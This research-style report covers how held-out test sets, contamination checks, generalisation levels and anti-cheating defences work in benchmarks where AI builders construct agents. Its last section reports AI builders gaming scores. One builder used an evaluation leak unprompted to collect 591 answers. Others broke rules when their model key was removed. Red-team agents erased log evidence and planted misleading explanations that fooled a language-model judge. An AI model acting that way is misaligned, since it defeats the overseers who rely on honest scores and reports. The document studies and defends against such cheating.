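Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It keeps the best score so far and repeats it until a new score beats it by a clear margin. The practical version sets that margin by comparing the new draft with the best one task by task. Suppose the best draft solved 44 of 60 problems, and a new draft solves 46, having gained six and lost four. The new draft would need a net gain of about three, so the builder would see 44 again and could not chase small differences that are probably luck.

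Neither guarantee is much use with benchmarks this small. By Dwork and colleagues' formulas, keeping the answers to 20 queries within 0.1 of their true values with 95% confidence would take a holdout set of more than 100,000 tasks, even if the method allowed for only one case of overfitting. The Ladder's formal guarantee is also almost meaningless with 60 tasks. These are worst-case results, and both methods may do far better in practice.

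Some evidence suggests that ordinary practice is less dangerous than the theory implies. Blum and Hardt's Kaggle contest had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and the leading entries did about as well on the private data as on the public leaderboard, within the range of chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one are effectively running the Ladder themselves. The result is less reassuring for AI builders because the Kaggle leaderboard used 3,600 items and returned a single number, whereas a builder with 60 problems and a mark for each can rewrite its agent around individual failures.

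The Meta-Agent Challenge avoids this issue by running the finished agent on the hidden tasks once, after the builder has stopped. With one agent and no feedback, the simple formula applies again. This makes the hidden score fair but not precise. For 60 problems and *k* = 1, the limit is still 0.18, and a more typical margin of error for an agent with 70% accuracy is about 0.12.

### Dividing the tasks three ways

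With only a development set and a test set, the builder must use the same tasks to create its drafts and to choose between them. A third set lets it use different tasks for each. VeRO does this for some subjects with its training, validation and test sets, and *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version developed at the business-software company ServiceNow.

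They first run the original agent and record how it fails. They then put about half the tasks into a pool for improving the agent, choosing them to cover different kinds of failure. This pool can be split again, so that there are three groups in all:

- **Search tasks.** The builder reads the full records of the agent's runs on these tasks and proposes a change to the harness.
- **Selection tasks.** A separate program uses these to decide whether to keep the change. The builder never sees the tasks, the agent's runs or the individual results.
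- **Holdout tasks.** These have no influence on any proposal or decision, and the researchers use them to measure how well the improvements carry over.

A proposed change must first make the agent pass one chosen task that it used to fail. The program then tests the change on the selection tasks and normally keeps it only if the average score rises. The builder learns whether the program kept the change, so each round reveals roughly one bit of information about the selection tasks, compared with up to 60 bits from a mark on every AIME problem. The rule resembles the Ladder but requires no minimum margin of improvement, so a change with a tiny, lucky gain can be accepted. The selection score therefore becomes inflated too, and a final holdout is still necessary.

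Esakkiraja and colleagues tried this on three sets of office and IT tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both builder and inner model. They made the selection set optional, but kept a holdout in every case. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Tasks used for improvement | Holdout tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench (diagnosing software faults) | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (IT service requests) | 22.0 | 15.1 |
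| AutomationBench (finance work) | 23.0 | 29.3 |

In the first two rows, the gain is about a third smaller on the holdout tasks, which is consistent with overfitting, but in the last row it is larger. The sets are small (ITBench has only 40 tasks altogether), so these differences could be partly chance. Even so, gains of 15 to 32 points on unseen tasks are hard to explain by overfitting. They are also better evidence than the paper's headline gains of 20 to 35 points, which include the tasks used for improvement.

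Wang and colleagues got a very different result. They divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 selection tasks and 34 final test tasks, and ran an existing method for improving harnesses automatically. On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average was 63.2% before and after.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, which may be too strong. The same method had gained only about two points when they searched and tested on all 89 tasks, so there was little improvement to lose, and a single task out of 34 is worth almost three points. But the result makes it unlikely that the method produced a large general gain that the small test set missed.

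The two studies may differ because of their tasks. ServiceNow's agents had to handle unfamiliar tools and unwritten office rules, and a harness can supply information about both to the model. Wang and colleagues suspect that Terminal-Bench needs little more than a command line and a basic prompt, so a better harness may not help much.

### Test questions in the training data

Locking the test questions in a separate container can keep a builder from seeing them during its session, but both the builder and the inner model may already know them from training. Every hidden task in the Meta-Agent Challenge comes from a public benchmark, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge contamination as a persistent risk.

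Contamination has different effects in the two models. If Qwen3-8B has memorised some AIME answers, every agent that calls it benefits, including the human-built baseline. Comparisons between builders are still partly valid, but the inflated scores may favour agents that let the model recall an answer over agents that make it work one out. If the builder has memorised the answers, it could put them in its agent, and only that agent would benefit. The auditing program looks for stored answers, but it would have more trouble with a prompt whose worked examples happen to resemble the test problems.

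The best evidence of contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, the source of the software-bug tasks. Its 500 problems were a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that models had seen the answers.

To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the fix and the description when prompted with little more than the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the wording of a comment in the original code.

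This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points that added to their scores. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix while asking questions, so it might have given away hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

The other reason is faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One failed any solution without a function named exactly `get_annotation`. Others checked for features that the description left out.

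The 59.4% figure applies only to those difficult problems, but that is still about 82 of the full 500. If these are evenly spread, around 41 of the 250 hidden tasks in the Meta-Agent Challenge are nearly impossible to solve by skill alone, though a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

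The built agents here use Claude Haiku 4.5, which OpenAI did not test. Haiku may well have seen the same material as Opus 4.5, since both come from the same company, but this is a guess. If it has, hiding half of the problems won't reveal it. Both halves come from the same public set, so memory would raise the development and hidden scores together, and the two could match even if both were too high.

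New or private questions are a better remedy. Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private, because the others are open-source software that models have probably seen. It also tests whether models appear to have memorised each program. Models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to remember, so Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, but it can't rule out some effect. A newer exam would help with the mathematics part of the Meta-Agent Challenge. The 2026 AIME took place after the release of Qwen3-8B, the inner model, so that model cannot have trained on it, though the latest builders might have.

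### Repeated submissions

A hidden test set works best the first time it is used. Public leaderboards encourage developers to look at their test score, change their system and submit it again. Developers who do this are using the test set for development, even if no builder ever sees a question.

Limiting each participant's feedback helps less when someone can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses this case for the Ladder and shows that the test data needed to keep the error below a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If someone opens ten accounts, the test set must be about ten times as large as it would be for one.

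In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the secret code stops the builder from running the hidden test, but it doesn't restrict the people who operate the benchmark. The software is open source, so a company could run its coding agent on the challenge every week, adjust the agent's instructions after each result, and publish the best score. Each run would follow the rules, but the published score would still be too high, for the reasons given in the worked example.

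The effect could be large because results vary so much between runs. With Kimi-K2.5 as the builder, the three hidden scores in mathematics were 0.317, 0.700 and 0.033. Lu and colleagues report the average, 0.350. A developer who reported only the best run would have doubled that score. Publishing every run, or fixing the number of runs beforehand, prevents this kind of selection. Neither prevents slow adaptation to the test set over months of releases. The only real remedy for that is to replace the questions.

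### Test tasks that resemble the development tasks

A hidden task can still be very similar to one the builder has practised on. All the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A random split would put problems from nearly every project in both the practice set and the test set. A builder could then raise its agent's score on the hidden tasks by giving it advice about the layout and conventions of Django, a web framework that is one of the 12. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the overlap in projects between the two sets small.

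In mathematics, the hidden exams resemble the practice exams much more closely, with the same format, level and range of topics. An agent that exploits these similarities deserves its score if the aim is to build a good AIME solver, but the score is weaker evidence that the builder can make an agent for mathematics in general. Programming contests have the same limitation. Science and command-line work are a harder test because the benchmark changes between practice and the hidden test.

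Kapoor and colleagues argued that the right holdout depends on the agent's purpose. Unseen examples of the same job are enough to test an agent built for one particular job, but an agent meant for many kinds of work must be tested on kinds that were absent from development. StarHarness makes the narrower claim, about one particular job. All 40 ITBench scenarios concern the same demonstration application, so the builder can learn how that application works from the search tasks and apply that knowledge to the holdout. This is useful for a company that wants an agent for its own systems, but the 31.7-point gain was measured on new faults in a familiar application and may not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

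## Does a built agent work on tasks unlike those it was tuned on?

A hidden test set usually contains new examples of the task the agent was tuned on, such as AIME exams from other years. Finding out whether the improvements also help with harder problems or another kind of work requires a different test. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from six computer games.

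### Five levels of generalisation

Suppose a builder tunes an agent on Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper in which the agent has to mark every hidden mine on a board. Xu and colleagues define five levels of test, each further from that practice than the one before:

| Level | Test tasks | Example for an agent tuned on Sweepmine |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Tasks the agent has already tried | The same boards again |
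| G1 | New instances of the same difficulty | New boards of the same size |
| G2 | Harder instances | Bigger boards with more mines |
| G3 | Other tasks that need the same main ability | Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules to work out |
| G4 | Tasks that need a different main ability | Farm, a game about planning crops |

An agent that had memorised its practice boards would do well only at G0. Good advice about counting mines should help on bigger boards but not in a farming task. A more general habit, such as checking every conclusion against the evidence, might help at all five levels.

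Xu and colleagues sort the games by the main ability each one needs. Sweepmine and Hero are reasoning games. The planning games are Farm, where the agent tries to make as much money as possible in a set number of days, and Combat, a card game with a series of fights and shops. The exploration games are MC (a browser version of Minecraft) and Astray (a maze).

The study tested three methods of improving an agent while keeping its inner model fixed. ACE edits a written playbook that the agent consults. AHE can also rewrite the agent's tools and the code around the model. HyperAgents uses a separate program to edit the agent's code. With each method, the agent plays one instance, the method uses the score and a full record of the game to change the agent, and the changed agent plays the next instance. This process doesn't use the held-out tasks.

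The practice and test tasks may overlap slightly. The task generator removes duplicates, but it treats two tasks with different random seeds as different even if they produce the same game.

### The Headroom-Closed Index

Like lift in VeRO, a plain gain in score is hard to interpret without knowing how good the agent was to begin with. Xu and colleagues allow for this with the *Headroom-Closed Index* (HCI):

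$$\text{HCI} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{reference} - \text{initial}}$$

An index of 50% means the agent covered half the distance from its initial score to a reference score. A negative index means it got worse.

Xu and colleagues do not explain how they set the reference score, but readers can work backwards from their results. On new instances of Farm, ACE raised its agent's score from 0.997 to 1.145, which gives an index of 81.3%.

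1. The gain is 1.145 − 0.997 = 0.148.
2. If that is 81.3% of the headroom, the headroom is 0.148 / 0.813 = 0.182.
3. The reference score is therefore 0.997 + 0.182 = 1.179.

HyperAgents' final score on the same instances is also 1.179. The reference appears to be the best score that any of the methods reached, in which case HyperAgents gets 100% automatically. In Combat, too, the reference matches HyperAgents' final score on both the new instances (1.433) and the harder ones (1.314). An index of 100% in these games means the best of the three methods, which may be far from perfect play. Adding a better method later would lower all the old percentages.

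The harder Farm instances don't fit this pattern. Their reference works out to about 1.30, well above the best final score of 1.069, so it must come from another source.

In the other four games, the reference is 1, the highest possible score. Farm and Combat have no such maximum because their scores compare the agent's result with a search program's, which the agent can beat. The Farm program, for instance, plants only one kind of crop each day, and a mixture can earn more.

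*RSIGym* (2026) uses the same formula but always sets the reference at 1, so old results stay comparable when better methods appear. This works for its five benchmarks, where no agent can score above 1. In Farm, HyperAgents' agent improved from 1.048 to 1.179, which the formula would turn into a meaningless −273%.

The index is also unstable when an agent starts close to the reference. AHE's score on replayed MC tasks fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which gives an index of −179.4% because less than 0.1 was left to gain. The same fall from a starting score of 0.5 would give an index of −35%. It is therefore safer to read the plain scores alongside the percentages.

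### New and harder instances

Across 18 combinations of three methods and six games, the agent's score rose in 16 on new instances of the same difficulty, 14 on harder instances, and only nine on another game of the same type. The improvements therefore became less reliable as the test tasks differed more from the practice tasks.

Scores on replayed tasks fell in eight of the 18 combinations, even though these tasks should be the easiest. Most of the drops were small, and a later edit can easily undo the benefit of an earlier one. G0 also reflects fewer rounds of improvement than G1. It compares the agent just before it first played a task with the agent that replays that task partway through the run, while G1 compares the original agent with the final one. These scores therefore don't show that agents handle new tasks better than old ones.

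The largest gains came in Combat:

| Method | New instances | Harder instances |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.533 → 0.592 | 0.227 → 0.385 |
| AHE | 0.674 → 1.427 | 0.301 → 1.196 |
| HyperAgents | 0.597 → 1.433 | 0.233 → 1.314 |

AHE and HyperAgents each wrote a solver, ordinary code that compares possible plans and picks the one that leaves the player with the most health. ACE could only add advice to its playbook. This probably explains most of the difference, and also why the gains held up on harder instances, since searching through card plays depends little on how strong the enemy is.

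Training on varied instances also mattered. When HyperAgents trained repeatedly on a single Combat instance, its agent scored 0.772 on new instances and 0.507 on harder ones, far below the scores in the table. However, training on harder instances did not help with hard tests. An agent trained on gradually harder instances scored 1.080 on those tests, compared with 1.314 for one trained on medium instances.

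Xu and colleagues emphasise that rankings can reverse on harder instances. In Farm, HyperAgents' agent beats AHE's at the practice difficulty, 1.179 to 1.080, but loses on harder instances, 0.942 to 1.069. This reversal is weak evidence about which method improves agents more, because each method starts with its own harness. On the harder instances, tuning raised the score of HyperAgents' agent from 0.857 to 0.942, while the score of AHE's agent fell slightly, from 1.073 to 1.069.

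Ranking the methods by the index instead gives the same order on new and harder instances in all four games with adjustable difficulty. The order changes only in MC and Astray, which have just five fixed test tasks each. The reversals are a good reason to test a finished agent on hard tasks before using it, but they are weak evidence that different methods suit easy and hard tasks.

### Other games

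The next table gives the change in score when an agent tuned on one game plays the other game of the same type:

| Tuned on → tested on | ACE | AHE | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero → Sweepmine | +0.100 | +0.168 | +0.178 |
| Sweepmine → Hero | −0.027 | −0.020 | −0.015 |
| Combat → Farm | +0.126 | −0.018 | +0.143 |
| Farm → Combat | +0.063 | +0.118 | −0.001 |
| Astray → MC | +0.050 | +0.045 | −0.050 |
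| MC → Astray | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.200 |

Practice on Hero helped all three agents at Sweepmine, but practice on Sweepmine helped none of them at Hero. The second result is closer to no transfer than to the decline Xu and colleagues describe, because the agents scored only about 0.1 at Hero to begin with and their scores could not fall much.

Tuning an agent on a different game can even work better than tuning it on the game it will be tested on. HyperAgents' agent scored 1.191 on Farm after tuning on Combat and 1.179 after tuning on Farm itself, a tiny gap. The gap was larger on Sweepmine, where the agent scored 0.264 after tuning on Hero and 0.205 after tuning on Sweepmine, though the Sweepmine tuning may have gone badly.

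For G4, Xu and colleagues report results only for HyperAgents, whose agent improved in five of eight pairings of games that need different abilities. In two of these, an agent tuned on Farm or Combat did better at Hero than one tuned on Hero. But tuning on Hero had lowered HyperAgents' score on new Hero instances from 0.100 to 0.085, so the Hero-tuned agent was not hard to beat.

How general a change looks may not predict whether it will help on other tasks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify the 915 changes that survived to the end of the main runs. It classified 36.5% of HyperAgents' changes as applicable beyond a single game, compared with 14.2% of ACE's and 7.8% of AHE's. Yet HyperAgents' agent improved in only two of the six rows above, while ACE's improved in four and AHE's in three.

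### What can games show?

Games suit this kind of experiment because researchers can generate as many new instances as they like, make them harder by a known amount, and score them exactly. With software bugs or legal work, it is much harder to measure how much more difficult one task is than another, or to find tasks that the inner model did not see in training.

But some of the games are unusually well suited to automatic improvement. In Combat, the agent can see exactly which cards it will draw and what the enemy will do, so a solver can calculate the consequences of every play. In Farm, the agent gets all the prices and growing times at the start. Most practical jobs don't provide complete information, and a builder usually can't replace the difficult part with a search program.

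The games are also only roughly sorted by ability. Farm is meant to be a planning game, but GPT-5.6 Sol linked 84% of the changes ACE made there to reasoning and only 48% to planning (one change could count as both). If Farm needs that much reasoning, going from Farm to Sweepmine may not test a different ability. This matters less for G1 and G2, which don't depend on the categories.

Wang and colleagues compared letting a model repeatedly rewrite its harness while working on a single task with letting it retry the task with an unchanged harness and notes from its previous attempt. Both approaches had the same budget. On the practical tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the tasks' own tests available as feedback, rewriting the harness averaged 75.5% and retrying averaged 76.9%. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules of an unfamiliar visual world, Claude Opus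 4.8 scored 77.5 with a changing harness and 43.3 with an unchanged one.

The models wrote themselves tools for the games, such as one that compares two frames and another that marks routes, whereas Terminal-Bench may need little beyond a command line. So a procedure can help a lot in games without helping on a practical job. Transfer between games is also untested, because the model adapted its harness to each game separately and nobody tried a harness adapted to one game on another.

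### Practical tasks: new instances

On practical work, the usual worry is that a builder will fill the harness with fixes for particular practice tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by banning any edit that mentions a specific task, test, file or function from the code under repair, or that adds code to check for words found only in certain tasks. The builder must ask whether each edit would help with a software library it has never seen, and discard the edit if not.

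Another rule requires new tools to do something concrete, such as running a test or installing a missing package. General reminders belong in the prompt or the memory file, because code that only displays a reminder cannot reliably detect when the reminder is relevant.

Zhang and colleagues used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for improvement and the other 450 for testing, with GPT-5.4 as both builder and inner model. The starting harness had a single command-line tool. They then added the parts of their method one at a time:

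| Harness | 50 practice tasks (%) | 450 held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| With the ban on task-specific edits | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| With feedback from the agent as well | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| With separate editing and merging as well | 66.0 | 60.4 |
| AHE, for comparison | 63.0 | 54.7 |

The ban produced most of the improvement. In the third row, the agent also reports after each failure what got in its way, and the builder uses these reports to plan its edits. This raised the practice score by four points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6, so someone judging by the practice score alone would have kept a change that lowered performance on held-out tasks.

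In the complete method, the builder edits the code and the written guidance in separate copies of the harness, keeps the better copy, and merges in useful edits from the other. The final gain of 8.8 points means about 40 more bugs fixed, too many to be explained by chance. But this is still a G1 test. Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks at random, and 231 of the 500 come from Django, so both groups contain many bugs from the same project. The ban on names and file paths makes this overlap harder to exploit, but the workflow may still suit the projects in this set especially well.

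AHE gained 3.1 points on Zhang and colleagues' held-out tasks, but it gained nothing on average in Wang and colleagues' test on 34 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, described in the previous section. The two studies used similar minimal harnesses, but Zhang and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, while Wang and colleagues set it to high. A model that reasons less may benefit more from a harness that specifies what to check. The difference in tasks could explain the gap equally well.

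### Practical tasks: other kinds of work

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, went further and ran each finished harness on benchmarks that had played no part in its development. Their method also restricts the builder, mainly in four ways:

- The number of separate edits the builder may combine in one proposal shrinks as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped.
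- A critic reads each proposal before testing and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the practice benchmark.
- A change that uses more tokens must raise the score enough to justify them.
- The builder gets a list of parts that have brought no recent gain, as candidates for deletion.

In the main comparison, Xia and colleagues tuned harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. They then tested the harnesses on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of office and professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents). The last column below averages the results on those three benchmarks.

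| Method | Legal practice tasks | New legal tasks | Other office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

These results are the clearest evidence that an ordinary hidden test set can miss differences between methods that appear on other kinds of work. All five methods gained about two points on new legal tasks, where Meta-Harness and RRSI tied. On other office work, RRSI gained about four points and Meta-Harness gained one, while AHE and TTHE made the agent worse. RRSI also had the smallest gain on the practice tasks, so choosing a method by its practice score would have ruled it out.

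The restrictions seem to be responsible. When Xia and colleagues removed them all, the practice score rose to 92.8 and the score on other office work fell to 40.3. Language models grade much of this work, so tuning might have led a harness to write in a style that they score highly. To rule this out, Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment with engineering design tasks that simulators grade automatically. A harness tuned on one such benchmark gained 4.3 points on another.

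In coding, much less of the improvement from tuning carried over to a different benchmark. A harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Xia and colleagues had tuned it, but only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The SWE-bench gains were smaller partly because both models already solved more than three-quarters of its tasks and had less room to improve.

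A tuned harness can also score higher just by using more computing. RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt at a legal task, against 1.56 million for the starting harness. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any such gain with the gain from using the same extra computing on repeated attempts. In their experiments, the average Terminal-Bench score rose from 68.2% to 72.3% when a model made five attempts at each task and chose the best without seeing the tests. The average fell to 67.4% after five rounds of revising the harness, also without the tests. Xia and colleagues show that their harness is cheaper than its rivals, but a comparison with repeated attempts would make a much stronger case that its gains come from better design.

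One reason for poor transfer is that different kinds of work favour different harnesses. In *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, in three harnesses on nearly 3,000 command-line tasks. A harness that explicitly tracks its progress did best in software development and debugging, one that makes the model reflect after each failure did best in scripting, and a simple general-purpose one did best in version control. Among the tasks that each harness attempted the same number of times, at least one harness solved 352, and only one harness solved 107 of those. Some of those 107 results are due to chance, because each harness had only one or two attempts per task. But if the differences between fields are real, a builder that tunes a harness for scripting may move it away from the best design for debugging.

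### Where the Meta-Agent Challenge fits

Lu and colleagues did not design the Meta-Agent Challenge around these levels, but its five subjects can be placed on them approximately:

| Subject | What changes between practice and the hidden test | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The year of the exam | G1 |
| Programming contests | The problems, from the same benchmark | G1 |
| Software bugs | The bugs and most of the projects, from the same benchmark | G1, but stricter than a random split |
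| Science | The whole benchmark | Between G1 and G3 |
| Command line | The whole benchmark | Between G1 and G3 |

AIME is the same task from one year to the next. Science comes closer to G3. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond were written by different people and cover different ranges of subjects, so advice tailored to one may not suit the other. But the challenge uses only the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA Diamond is also multiple-choice, so the agent does the same job in both. The change in Xia and colleagues' experiment, from law to other office work, is bigger.

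No subject tests G2 properly. A proper test would need practice and test tasks of the same kind with a known difference in difficulty. In science, the difficulty probably changes in the opposite direction, from very hard practice questions to somewhat easier test questions. No part of the challenge tests G4 either. A builder that does well in all five subjects has shown that it can make five specialised agents, but not that any of them would work outside its own subject.

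The challenge also lacks the before-and-after comparison that the levels depend on, because its builders start without an agent and so have no initial score. In science and command-line work, a drop from the development score to the hidden score could mean overfitting or just a harder benchmark. Running the same human-built baseline on both sets would distinguish the two. If a built agent beat the baseline by 15 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only three on GPQA Diamond, most of its advantage would not have carried over.

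A basic G4 test would take little work to add. The mathematics and science agents use the same inner model and the same `solve` method, so researchers could run the finished mathematics agent on GPQA Diamond after changing little more than the answer format. They could then compare its score with that of the minimal agent they already use as a science baseline.

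## How is the score protected against cheating?

The builder in these benchmarks has to get the highest score it can, and it works unsupervised for hours. It may find ways to raise the score without making a better agent, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A hidden test set makes stored development answers useless, but other ways of cheating would raise the hidden score too, so benchmark organizers also have to secure the scoring system.

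Meta-agent benchmarks are harder to secure than most because the scoring program has to run code written by the AI system being tested, rather than just compare its answers with a key. That code therefore runs close to the code that decides the score. The AI system also needs a connection to a language model, and a forbidden call to another model can look much like a permitted one.

Even ordinary agent benchmarks are often insecure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated audit that produced working exploits for all ten popular benchmarks it examined. On nine of them, the exploits reached nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

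Cheating in a meta-agent benchmark takes roughly four forms:

- obtaining questions or answers that the researchers meant to withhold
- using a forbidden model, or more of the permitted one than the budget allows
- altering the program that calculates or records the score
- misleading whoever checks the run afterwards, by hiding evidence or giving a false explanation

Researchers test defences by telling an AI system to attack them. To learn how often builders cheat unprompted, researchers have to leave cheating out of the instructions. The two experiments' results shouldn't be mixed, because a builder that cheats successfully on request might never do it otherwise.

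### The Meta-Agent Challenge's defences

The separate containers and the secret code described earlier are meant to stop the builder from accessing the answers and the hidden test while it works.

Every call to the inner model goes through a proxy that counts and logs the calls and enforces the quota. This makes it harder for a builder to switch to a stronger model or exceed its budget. Another program scans the builder's Python files for forbidden libraries and connections. According to the instructions, the researchers also monitor the network, and breaking the rules means immediate disqualification.

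The last defence is an auditing agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and examines each finished trial. It reads the submitted program, the log of the builder's session, the evaluation records and the final score. Lu and colleagues gave it a checklist of eight kinds of violation, including stored answers, unauthorised models, systematic guessing and tampering with the score. Another item is a high score from a program that looks too simple to have achieved it. Judging this takes some care, because a short program that uses majority voting can score well without cheating. The auditor marks the trial as clean, suspicious or cheating and lists its evidence.

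### The flagged trials

The main results cover 117 trials, three for each of 39 combinations of builder and subject. The auditor flagged five of the trials. Lu and colleagues report that the other defences blocked every attempt to cheat and that no flagged trial had an inflated test score.

The published scores fit that account. At least three of the flagged trials came from GPT-5.3-Codex, and they produced its lowest scores in mathematics (0.017), software bugs (0.060) and command-line tasks (0.135). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.468 in a flagged trial on software bugs, almost the same as the 0.464 it scored in its best unflagged trial. The low scores could mean that GPT-5.3-Codex wasted time on cheating, or that it tried cheating because its honest drafts were failing.

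The best-documented case occurred in science, while the researchers were still developing the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex found that the evaluation service could leak information and, without being told to, used the leak to collect all 591 development questions and their answers. The answers did not help on the hidden test set, which Lu and colleagues take as confirmation that held-out evaluation is robust.

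This conclusion is only partly justified. In science, the development and hidden questions come from different benchmarks, so an answer key to one set was unlikely to help with the other. The case shows the value of using different questions, but the design was also supposed to keep every answer from the builder, and 591 leaked. Because the builder was collecting development answers, its failure on the hidden set is weak evidence of how well the system protected the test answers.

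### Trials without a working model

Lu and colleagues wanted examples of cheating to test the auditor on. They first told coding agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation system, but the agents refused almost every time. So they took away the key that lets the built agent call its inner model, without telling the builder to cheat. This made honest success nearly impossible, because an agent can do very little without a model.

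The builder broke the rules in seven of eight trials and produced a valid agent in the other, despite the missing key. The auditor flagged only 4% of ordinary trials, and the difference shows how strongly behaviour can depend on whether an honest route is available. The higher rate is not an estimate of how often builders cheat in normal conditions.

Some of the seven violations may also have been less deliberate than they look. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures cheating by AI agents, avoids obviously impossible tasks because an agent may decide that the assignment is broken and try to repair it. A builder that finds its key missing might look for another one for the same reason. This would still break the rules, but perhaps without any intent to deceive.

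### How reliable is the auditor?

A human annotator judged the same eight trials and agreed with the auditor on all of them. Eight is a small number, though. If the auditor's true rate of agreement with the annotator is *p*, the chance of agreeing eight times in a row is *p*⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence (one-sided):

$$p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

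So the perfect result doesn't rule out an auditor that is wrong in almost a third of cases.

A bigger problem is that only one of the eight trials was clean, so an auditor that called every trial cheating would have agreed with the annotator on seven. Most trials in the main results are probably clean, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the auditor wrongly flagged 4% of 117 clean trials, it would raise about five flags, which is the number it raised. Lu and colleagues describe the five as genuine attempts to cheat, of several kinds, so they probably aren't false alarms, but the validation can't rule that out.

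The auditor may also have missed some cheating. Applying the same formula to the seven violations gives a lower bound of 65% on the share of cheating the auditor catches. At that rate, five correct flags would suggest about eight cheating trials, three of them undetected. These would be the most worrying, because the finding that no score was inflated covers only the flagged trials. Subtle cheating may also be harder to recognise than what builders do when they have no working model.

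Another concern is that Claude Opus 4.6 is both the auditor's model and one of the builders. The auditor marked all 15 of Opus 4.6's trials as clean, while at least four of the five flags went to GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These verdicts may well be correct. But *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, never uses a language-model judge to produce a score, citing evidence that such judges can favour their own outputs, miss errors in code and be swayed by text inserted into the material.

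A person could check a random sample of the trials that the auditor passed. If a sample of 50 contained no cheating, the rate among all passed trials would be below about 6%, with 95% confidence. A second auditor from another company could read all 117 trials to help show whether Opus 4.6 is lenient towards itself.

### Telling builders to cheat

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger test for Singularity-Bench. They had three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) study the benchmark's code and propose ways to gain an unfair advantage. They turned each proposal into a set of instructions, and a fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried them out in the full evaluation system. Testing a system by attacking it to find its weaknesses is called *red-teaming*.

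The first target was Harbor, a widely used framework for evaluating agents. Harbor runs the builder in a restricted container, then switches to a container with full privileges to check and score the work. An attack counted as a success if the submission got a higher score than it deserved. Attacks succeeded on all six Singularity-Bench tasks, even though the builder had no internet access. The paper lists 22 successful attacks, but these are a selection, so they don't give a success rate.

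Zhou and colleagues then added a language-model judge, which used a checklist to inspect every file the builder left. They list six attacks that still worked, one for each task. Some erased evidence from the builder's logs, which Harbor left editable. Others used existing weaknesses in the scoring stage to interfere with the judge. In a few cases, the builder left a harmless-sounding explanation among its files and the judge accepted it. Tighter access controls would not necessarily prevent this, because the judge can draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate records.

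The Meta-Agent Challenge also uses Harbor, and its auditor reads similar material. The benchmark adds its own evaluation container and proxy, so an attack that works on plain Harbor may fail there. But none of the eight trials used to validate the auditor included a builder told to fool it, so its resistance to deliberate deception is largely untested.

### Breakwater

Zhou and colleagues responded by building *Breakwater*, an extension of Harbor with five safeguards. Each deals with a weakness that the attacks had exposed:

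| Weakness in Harbor | Safeguard in Breakwater |
|---|---|
| The builder can replace standard software that the scorer will use later. | The system takes a digital fingerprint of the installed programs before and after the session. Any difference means automatic failure. |
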